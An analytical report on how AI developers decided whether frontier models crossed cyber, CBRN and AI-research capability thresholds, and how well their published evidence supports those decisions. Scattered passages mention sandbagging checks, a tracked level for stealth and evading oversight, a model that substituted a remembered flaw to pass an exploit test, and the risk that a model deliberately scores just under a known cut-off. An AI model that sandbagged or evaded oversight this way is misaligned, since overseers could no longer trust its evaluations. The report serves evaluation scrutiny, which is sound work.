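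### Why both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and called them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. They followed GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI had set out the evidence in September.

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for the first ability on a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas.

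Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI discounted that result because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

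The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two successes of its own. OpenAI had to judge whether two were enough, and this time it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

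### What OpenAI discloses about its reasoning

The public documents contain the Safety Advisory Group's conclusions but little about how it reached them. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI disclosed that the group recommended the High designation and later found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI did not say how the group weighed the SecureBio findings against the flat scores, or whether any member disagreed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the group's recommendation separately from company leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch, but again gave only the outcome of each.

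OpenAI says it withholds some details for security reasons. It publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because the full version could help attackers. It keeps its detailed weapons scenarios private for the same reason, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. It also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into, since some copies might still lack a fix. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI says that publishing the pandemic experts' specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas.

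These are good reasons to withhold weapons scenarios and exploits, but they don't explain why OpenAI didn't indicate how much weight it gave each test or how close it thought o3 was to High. It could have published both without describing any step of an attack.

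## How did Google move from "could not rule out" to "not reached" and back?

OpenAI kept its precautionary designation in biology from one model to the next, while Google dropped its own within four months and reinstated it the following year.

The "could not rule out" designation began with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tests several lines of reasoning in parallel. It differed so much from the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro already assessed that Google DeepMind ran full evaluations on it. In the model card of 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that "we cannot rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached" the critical level for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. That wording appears only in the passage on safeguards. The entry in the table of results is milder, stating that more evaluation was needed. Google DeepMind's only firm finding was that the model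 had reached the alert threshold.

In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind answered the question it had left open in August, writing that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" (CCL stands for critical capability level). It added that Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, had not reached even the alert threshold under Google's revised framework. The report gives no other details about the analysis, such as when Google did it, what tests or experts it used, or which definition of the critical level it applied. The word "confirmed" is puzzling, because Google had not reached a conclusion in August.

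### What Google knew in August

Google DeepMind based the August alert on the model's general ability and a red-teaming exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. The experts worked through attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind did not publish the estimates.

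Other results suggested limits to the model's abilities. Some of its answers to open-ended questions were precise and potentially usable, but they didn't consistently get a user past every major obstacle. Outside testers, who had only interim results, found occasional errors that a user would need expert knowledge to notice. Such errors could make the plan fail for an attacker with few resources. Given this mixed evidence, "cannot rule out" was a fair description.

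Google released the model with filters, rate limits, and two-stage monitoring. An automated system flagged possible misuse, then people, including weapons experts, reviewed the flagged conversations and could have accounts disabled. Google DeepMind argued that anyone building a weapon would need many conversations over a long period, giving the monitoring more chances to catch them. It also wrote an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. The public card lists the safeguards but has no figures on how often they stopped a request for weapons help.

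### How the threshold changed

In September 2025, between the two documents, Google revised its framework and redefined the critical level:

| Part of the definition | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the model provides | Significant assistance with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios |
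| What must result | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Including attackers with medium resources makes the threshold easier to reach, since they can do more with the same advice, but basing it on expected harm instead of ability could make it much harder to reach.

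For example, suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Under the old definition, tripling it could well count as a substantial increase in ability. Under the new one, whether the model reaches the threshold also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. If five people try and a success would kill 1,000, the model adds 5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths. If "severe" began at 1,000 expected deaths, the model would be over the old threshold and well under the new one. With 60 attackers instead of five, it would add 1,200 expected deaths and be over both.

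There is a good argument for the new definition, because people care about harm and a model's ability is only one cause of it. But it depends on quantities that no test of the model can measure, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack. Google DeepMind based its estimates of harm on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgment of its own staff, and it did not publish the scenarios or the estimates. Readers are therefore even less able than before to reconstruct the conclusion from the test results.

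### The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

Google used similar kinds of evidence for both models, so the results can be set side by side:

| Evidence | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | Gemini 3 Pro, November |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better than earlier Gemini models on every benchmark shown | Significantly better on laboratory work; no significant change on virology troubleshooting |
| Open-ended questions | More detailed, sometimes more accurate, some answers potentially usable | Mostly accurate, but little that was not on the web and too little detail to act on |
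| Expert red-teaming | Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack | Minimal uplift, mainly time savings |
| Outside testing | Some increase in ability, with inconsistent answers | Saved time for trained users; little or even negative value for others |
| Laboratory trial with novices | None reported | Preliminary results considered, but not published in the report |
| Conclusion | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided | Neither reached |

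The multiple-choice results don't explain the more reassuring conclusion. Google DeepMind treats low scores on such questions as an indirect sign of safety, but Gemini 3 Pro scored at least as high as Deep Think on the benchmarks the company discusses, and notably higher on questions about cloning DNA.

The case for "not reached" rests on the other rows, which agree. Google's experts and the outside testers both found that the model's answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. In the red-teaming, experts went through each scenario stage by stage, with a short summary of what an attacker could find on the internet alone, and tried to get something better from the model. Mostly, the model only helped them find public information faster. In the nuclear domain, the answers were generally accurate and usable, so the conclusion there depended on how little they added to what was already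 on the web.

The outside finding about trained users is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Chemical and biological testers thought Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training but would do little for people with less. That would be reassuring if the threshold covered only novices, but Google had just extended it to attackers with medium resources, some of whom might have training or be able to hire someone who does. Whether the saved time mattered depends on who counts as "medium resourced" in the reference scenarios. For radiological and nuclear risks, a separate evaluation rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

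Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories and co-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The trial compared laboratory novices with and without AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind called the results "a useful signal" but did not report what they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also older than Gemini 3 Pro, which might have helped novices even if Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

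Most of the other CBRN tests used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro too. Google DeepMind judged that the final version wasn't meaningfully more capable, and limited extra tests gave it no reason to repeat the full set. It ran automated checks in every domain for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly to avoid seeming dangerous. It reports reading transcripts by hand for sandbagging only in the AI research and misalignment tests, where it found no examples. The published evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging is therefore weaker for CBRN.

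Google DeepMind used all of this to make what it calls a "holistic, expert-led decision" on whether it could rule out severe additional harm. The phrase fairly describes how people weigh different kinds of evidence, but it isn't a rule that anyone else could apply. Google DeepMind did not publish how much weight it gave each source, who the experts were, or whether they disagreed. Samadi also points out that the public claim about Gemini 3 Pro is spread across a model card, the safety report and a supplement on methods, so a reader has to assemble the argument before testing it.

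Even so, "not reached" is easier to accept here than for hacking, where the conclusion was based on one set of simulated attacks. Several groups tested the model's CBRN knowledge in different ways, and all found that it couldn't give complete instructions. If they were right, that weakness would limit the harm under either definition.

### New evidence, a new threshold or a new method?

New evidence could explain why Google changed its mind about Deep Think. In August, it had promised further study and was still waiting for outside testers to finish. Their final results may have shown that the model's errors were too serious for an attacker to overcome. The laboratory trial may also have made Google less worried about written answers in general. However, the trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind does not link the trial to the Deep Think decision.

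The new threshold could explain the change without any new evidence. As in the example of the five attackers, Google could have kept every expert estimate from August and still concluded that the expected harm was below a severe scale. Google DeepMind mentions the Deep Think analysis just before presenting results "under the updated FSF" (Frontier Safety Framework), which may mean that it judged Deep Think by the old definition, though the order of two sentences is weak evidence.

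Google had also changed its method, which can change a result even when the definition and the model stay the same. It said the new approach assessed real-world harm more directly than its earlier focus on "model capability in isolation". In August, experts estimated the time an attacker would save as one of two measures of uplift. In November, experts again found time savings, but Google DeepMind judged them insufficient to cause severe additional harm. Giving the red-teamers a written summary of what was available online may also have lowered their estimates, if the earlier group had underestimated what a determined person can find by searching.

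To separate these explanations, Google would have to change one thing at a time. If it applied the August definition to everything it knew by November and still concluded "not reached", the new evidence alone would have been enough to change the result. Applying the November definition to the August evidence would show whether the redefinition alone was enough. Google has published neither comparison, and either change might have been enough on its own.

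More is known about why Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind links that result to its updated framework, which it considers "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The benchmark scores support this explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well as Deep Think, and a change of model alone would not be expected to lower the alert status. But the red-teaming results were also more reassuring, so the new threshold may not be the whole explanation. The model still met the alert threshold for hacking after the revision, so Google had not raised every threshold above the model's capabilities.

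The change of status affected the approval process more than it affected users. Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. Its filters were meant to block answers that would give concrete help with an attack, while allowing textbook material and requests for education, research or defence. But because the model was below every critical level, Google did not have to show that those safeguards worked well enough.

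In April 2026, Google added a tracked level for CBRN, which covers some of the cases that a definition based on severe harm excludes. A model reaches this level if it gives the same kinds of attackers enough uplift to create a material risk of significant but less than severe harm.

### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next flagship model on 30 September 2026 and described it as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. The model became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety.

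With Argon, Google returned to "cannot rule out" for its critical CBRN level. It justified the release with safety cases, arguing that safeguards bring the risk below the thresholds. The two statements are compatible because Google applies its critical levels to what a model could do without safeguards, and its safety cases to the product people use.

But this reassurance differs from the one Google gave about Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025, Google argued that the model could not give attackers enough help even without safeguards. That argument would still hold if someone jailbroke the model or stole its weights. An argument based on filters and monitoring would fail in either case, so the quality of Argon's safeguards matters much more.

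The hacking results show most clearly that Google could no longer rely on its tests for reassurance. Argon solved all 12 of Google's simulated attacks, compared with 5 for the previous generation. Gemini 3 Pro had solved none of 13 in November 2025, so the 5 must reflect a later model, different challenges or better elicitation, and the three scores don't form a single trend. If the 12 attacks were independent draws from a large pool, Argon's result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate from about 78% to 100%. Because Argon solved every challenge, the test can't show the limit of its ability. The result doesn't prove that Argon could successfully attack a well-defended company, but Google can no longer cite failures on simulated attacks as evidence that it couldn't.

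Google ruled out some other levels with what it called reasonable confidence. That wording is more candid than "not reached" alone, but neither it nor "rule out" indicates how small a probability Google had in mind.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about twelve pages on CBRN, with separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels. Fixed test questions come after both assessments, under the heading of additional evaluations, which suggests that they now play a supporting role. Another passage discusses whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately did badly, which the CBRN section for Gemini 3 Pro did not cover.

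The report also assesses Argon against a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of its own circumstances. In 2025, Google used almost the same definition for a critical level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. In April 2026, Google kept the wording but placed it in the lower tier, so a model that reaches this level triggers periodic assessments of residual risk but does not automatically require a safety case.

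The definition of the stealth level also uses the phrase "cannot rule out". A model reaches this level when its abilities mean that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Reaching the level therefore does not mean Google has found that the model would do so. Google can accept the remaining risk either because its safeguards are good enough or because it considers the model very unlikely to have the necessary inclinations. The second argument depends on evidence about how the model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

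Google DeepMind published an eleven-page assessment of loss-of-control risk that sets out its scope, details and main assumptions separately. This lets an outsider dispute one assumption without reconstructing the whole argument. The report also includes a finding that Argon had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research as a whole.

The public material on misuse safeguards is an eight-page chapter on cybersecurity and CBRN. It addresses how much of the dangerous material the safeguards catch (coverage) and how well they withstand people trying to get around them (robustness). Elsewhere in the report, Google DeepMind describes monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. This is a clear advance on August 2025, when the public had only a list of measures for Deep Think and knew that an internal safety case existed.

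Coverage and robustness are only part of a safety case. According to its framework, Google assesses residual risk by combining test results with "expert-driven estimates of other parameters". These include how likely people are to misuse the model, what the consequences would be, and how much its abilities might improve after the assessment. An outsider can compare the safeguard results with other tests, but would need those estimates and the level of risk Google was prepared to accept to check the claim that risk is below the threshold.

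## Why were other models judged to be below a threshold?

Google justified releasing Gemini 4 Argon by pointing to the model's safeguards. In the spring of 2025, developers mostly made the simpler claim that their models weren't capable enough to need stronger safeguards. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman examined this claim for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and concluded that the companies' published evidence was mostly inadequate.

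The companies cite their test results as the reason to believe that a model isn't too dangerous. But many of the scores look high, and some match or beat those of human experts, so readers need to know why such scores are compatible with safety. Stein-Perlman found that the companies rarely explained this. They didn't publish their thresholds or didn't explain what the thresholds meant, and they didn't say what results would have changed their minds. He also argued that they often tested models with poor tools or too few attempts, so the models were probably more capable than the scores suggested.

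If he is right, the reports' arguments are bad, but their conclusions may still be true. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an earlier critique of OpenAI's tests on o1-preview, provides a useful check, which is whether each test is clearly easier than the dangerous task of helping a novice. A model that fails an easier test presumably can't do the dangerous task either, but failing a harder test is little evidence that it can't.

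### OpenAI's o3 and biology

When OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold in April 2025, it warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It had already said this about deep research, an earlier product. Its published evidence on o3 consisted of four sets of written questions, with no trial with novices.

Stein-Perlman's claim that OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat the experts on three of the four sets is slightly too strong. All the models beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus answers. On faulty laboratory protocols, only a version of o3 with web access and no refusals scored at least as high as the median expert. That version matters most because it is the closest to what a determined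 attacker might extract, though OpenAI later lowered its score too.

OpenAI didn't argue that o3 gave novices too little help to reach the High threshold. It said that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, and that this risk was limited because experts already know so much, but that doesn't address how much o3 could help a novice. OpenAI could have argued that o3 was below High because it had not reached the expert consensus on two of the tests. But, as with Anthropic's test of weapons knowledge, that is a very high bar for a threshold about helping novices.

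OpenAI also described its scores as a lower bound on the model's ability, so if o3 scored just below the High threshold, the tests could hardly rule out that it had crossed it. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, that uncertainty would probably have triggered stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's framework did not default to them when a crossing couldn't be ruled out.

OpenAI put a monitor on biological requests even though it had judged o3 to be below High, so the judgment made less difference to users than it otherwise would have. Red-teamers had produced 309 unsafe conversations in a campaign of about a thousand hours, and the monitor missed four of them in a simulation. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. The judgment did mean that OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report on whether such protections were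 sufficient.

OpenAI gave a stronger argument for its conclusion about hacking. Part of it has the same weakness, since o3 solved 59% of professional-level challenges within 12 attempts and OpenAI considered this insufficient without saying what would be enough. But OpenAI also had o3 attack two simulated networks, one of them deliberately easy. The model failed on both, even with a rough plan of the attack, and succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. A model that can't break into a simplified network even with a plan is unlikely to carry out a serious attack alone. These tests don't show how much o3 could help a human hacker, but the security company Pattern Labs judged that it would help a moderately skilled one only a little.

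### Gemini 2.5 Pro and biology

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives results on six sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. The model beat every earlier Gemini model on all six. Google published no cut-off or human scores to compare these results with, so they give no reason to think that the model was below the critical level.

The conclusion therefore rests on open-ended questions, which Google's experts used to assess the model's knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They found that the model could lower barriers at several stages of an attack, but "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Google published neither the questions nor the grades. It also used outside testers, but reported only its internal results.

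Whether that is reassuring depends on the bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has five, and an attacker without the model has a 20% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all five is about 0.03%. A model that raises the chance to 50% at four of them and doesn't help with the fifth would raise the overall chance to 1.25%, about 39 times as high. Such a model would not enable progress consistently or completely, but it might well produce the "substantial increase in ability" in Google's definition of the critical level. If the attacker had no chance at the fifth bottleneck, however, the overall chance would stay at zero and Google's argument would be sound. Google did not publish which bottlenecks remained or how hard they were.

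Gemini 2.5 Pro was also below Google's alert threshold for these weapons, though Google gave no figure for the threshold. Because an alert threshold is meant to give early warning, Google didn't repeat the weapons tests on an updated version in May. Less than three months later, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level. It eventually decided that the model had not, but the safety margin seems to have been smaller than a reader of the May model card would have expected.

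Outsiders could not examine any of this when the model came out. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote Kevin Bankston of the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager". Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until it released the model to all users. If the tests were unfinished, Google had released the model before it had all the test results. Holding back the results would affect only what the public could check.

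Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller report when the final version became available. By 9 May, the card had grown to 17 pages and included the results on dangerous capabilities. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise, made at an international summit in 2024, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. The company replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those who had tested its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In its reply, the company didn't explain why the results had come out so long after the model.

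### Claude Opus 4 and hacking

Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used "ASL-3" informally for a model that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite attackers work on a larger scale. It concluded that Opus 4 did not "demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities", without comparing any score with a cut-off.

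Opus 4 had up to 30 attempts at each challenge. It solved 12 of 15 on web applications, 8 of 22 on cryptography, 5 of 9 on breaking into remote servers, 4 of 8 on reverse engineering and 2 of 4 on networks, for a total of 31 out of 58 (53%). Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, a report on the same evaluation, also gives a total of 31, but out of 48 (65%).

Anthropic considered two kinds of test the key indicators of catastrophic risk. One was the network challenges, on which the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of four. The other was a set of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, which the model attacked using specialised software. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already fully succeeded on two, so as Stein-Perlman points out, Opus 4 must have done very well. In its card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic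 gave a reason to discount such results: the software handled the low-level details of the attack and didn't yet work outside these scenarios. Anthropic didn't repeat this when it reported on Opus 4.

In the older card, Anthropic also gave part of the missing decision rule, writing that a model would need to solve nearly 100% of the easy and medium challenges on remote servers before it could meaningfully assist real operations. Opus 4 solved five of seven, or 71%, so the conclusion follows by that standard. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic kept the requirement of "consistent success" but dropped the figure.

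The standard is debatable, because someone who can check results and try again may get a lot of help from a tool that works 71% of the time. Anthropic accepted this for attacks on web applications, where it thought models could be useful "even with moderate success rates", but it treated those attacks as less than catastrophic.

Another rule in the older card required harder tests once a model had solved medium challenges on networks, on remote servers and in at least one other category. Opus 4 did this, and Anthropic gave it 14 hard challenges, none of them on networks. It solved three. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) adds that the model had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. This is a plausible reason to think it couldn't run a major attack, but Anthropic still gave no threshold.

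Anthropic was clearer about AI research. It had committed in advance to closer scrutiny of any model that scored above 0.6 on one set of research tasks, and Opus 4 scored 0.355. But Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440, and Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 scored lower partly because the prompts had been tuned mainly for Sonnet 3.7.

### How better elicitation can undo a rule-out

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so the model is more likely to be judged below a threshold. The most dramatic example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta gave each model a whole program and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without letting the model write out any reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on one group of tests, and Meta concluded from the results that language models in their present state weren't likely to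 disrupt hacking or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran the tests. They let the models reason, read the code piece by piece, run scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps in each attempt. They also repeated Meta's original method, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the same group of tests were:

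| Method | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, no reasoning or tools | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model work as a human researcher would. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, scoring 0.21 after twenty attempts with the tools and 0.19 without them. Small details also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

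The same test gave a perfect score when rerun with ordinary tools, so Meta's test could not support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been true. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers much in their daily work, since every test program contained a flaw and real researchers first have to work out where to look. They tested OpenAI's and Google's models, so their results don't show what Meta's models could do.

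The second example is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, scored so that a starting solution gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Anthropic ran four of the tasks in early 2025. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24, and its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had previously reported a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The two testers' results for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's test.

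Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but the gap could also reflect how each organisation ran and scored the tasks. The gap shows that 0.24 was a poor estimate of the most Sonnet 3.7 could do, but not that the model was over a threshold, since even 0.51 is about half of an expert's score. Anthropic also had other evidence, including that Sonnet 3.7 solved 23% of a set of difficult programming problems, against a threshold of 50%. However, if elicitation was weak on one test, it may have been weak on others, and outsiders usually can't see enough to check.

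Google first reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated it using METR's method, which gives the model credit for several attempts, and got 0.73. Google still concluded that the model was below its critical levels for AI research, citing its poor median performance. A published score can therefore depend heavily on how the developer counts attempts.

Whether a model's single-attempt score or its best score from several attempts is more relevant depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer, as with the best-of-30 biology scores for Opus 4. Picking the best result is easy when a computer can score the results automatically, as on RE-Bench. OpenAI says it counts only one attempt in some software tests because a real engineer doesn't see the hidden checks in advance. Anthropic once planned to count any success in ten tries, because a model that succeeds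 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. The higher score is safer for judging that a model is below a threshold, because overestimating a model only leads to unnecessary safeguards.

### Why similar models received different designations

Within about five weeks in spring 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reached three different conclusions about biology:

| Model | Who gets help, and compared with what | Main published evidence | Conclusion |
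|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Novices; tools available in 2021 | Four sets of written questions | Below High, but "on the cusp" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attackers with few resources; no generative AI | Six sets of multiple-choice questions; a summary of experts' assessments | Critical level not reached |
| Claude Opus 4 | People with basic technical training; online resources of 2023 | Planning trial, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and written questions | Could not rule out the threshold |

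The models may really have differed, but o3 didn't look clearly safer than Opus 4 on the written tests. Both beat the experts on the harder version of SecureBio's virology test, as did the two Claude models that Anthropic kept below its threshold.

The burden of proof explains the pattern better than the choice of baseline does. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was below its threshold, while OpenAI only had to determine whether o3 had reached High. The baselines should have had the opposite effect. OpenAI compared its model with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with those of 2023, so OpenAI should have reached its threshold sooner, other things being equal. Anthropic also had a specific reason for doubt from its planning trial, which no written test could provide. OpenAI might have found a similar reason if it had run such a trial on o3. Without results from the same tests on all three models,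 outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

The disagreement didn't last long. About three months later, Stein-Perlman observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. In November, however, Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the threshold.

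The conclusions about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been right, since novices with access to both models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues got no significant benefit on the core tasks. A reader commenting on *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* had already argued that high thresholds are reasonable because real work requires a memory for long projects and learning on the job, which the tests don't measure. But the reader couldn't see why, in that case, Anthropic had worried about only one of the two Claude 4 models.

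### Do the reasons for secrecy cover the decision rules?

Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a detailed account of where a model helps and where it fails could help an attacker choose which steps to use it for. Anthropic shares its complete weapons assessment only with outside testers, and the US nuclear agency that tests its models gives Anthropic only high-level results.

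Secrecy also protects tests from contamination. OpenAI could call its know-how questions uncontaminated because it had never published them. Google withholds the prompts for some of its general safety tests even from the team building the model, so that the team can't train the model to pass them.

Neither reason applies much to decision rules. A statement such as "we would have treated o3 as High if it had beaten the expert consensus on both laboratory tests" would not help someone make a weapon or help a model memorise an answer. A developer's staff already know the cut-off, so publishing it would not give them a new temptation to aim just below it, and would make it easier for outsiders to notice if they did.

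A better argument for secrecy is that a future model that had read about a cut-off in training might deliberately score just under it. The developer could avoid this by publishing the cut-off for each model only after testing that model, and by changing the tests for the next one. Anthropic has published a 0.6 cut-off on research tasks and thresholds for individual biology tests, which suggests that developers can safely disclose at least part of their reasoning. A threshold may also be vague because the developer hasn't settled on a precise one, which is understandable in a young science but isn't a security reason.

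### What had changed by 2026

In some areas, developers have stopped claiming their models are below the threshold. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", so it didn't have to explain, as it had for Sonnet 4, why the smaller model was safe without them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking, less than a year after o3.

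Tests have also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card lists a virology test in which the model must select several correct options, whereas o3 took an easier version with one answer per question. OpenAI's later cards also compare some scores with indicative thresholds, so readers can see how close a model came on those tests. Outside testers now supply some of the human comparisons that Google left out in 2025. SecureBio, for example, publishes its pre-release assessments of OpenAI's models alongside experts' scores, though it cautions that many of the experts answered only some of the questions.

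Developers still rarely explain how they combine the results. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the section on AI research has a separate heading for the "Safety Level determination", but the section on hacking only lists tests and their results.

Low scores are also becoming rarer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By April 2026, the institute had moved on to multi-step simulated attacks because its earlier tests had become too easy for models.

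## What replaces the tests when they no longer settle the question?

A developer can use a test to rule out a capability only while models fail it. Suppose Heron's developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could replace a junior AI researcher, and sets it programming tasks that any model able to do that job would pass 99% of the time. If models that can't do the job pass only 5% of the time and Heron fails, the developer's estimate falls to about 0.3%. A generation later, models that can't do the job have improved enough to pass 95% of the time. When the new Heron passes, the estimate rises only from 20% to 20.7%. The developer has learned almost nothing because the test is saturated.

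By February 2026, Anthropic had found that most of its automated tests of AI research ability "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out its threshold, according to a passage of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card quoted by *The Memo* (2026). Outside testers have the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were also getting harder to measure in METR's tests of public models. Developers can write harder tests, but a task that resembles months of open-ended research takes a long time to build, run and grade.

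### Asking the staff

Anthropic placed both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Both system cards warned that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely only on subjective assessments.

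For Opus 4.6, the main subjective assessment was a survey of 16 employees. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, because Anthropic gave METR the questions. The most important one was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Eleven of the 16 chose the most reassuring answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

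Anthropic then messaged those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the published summary was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

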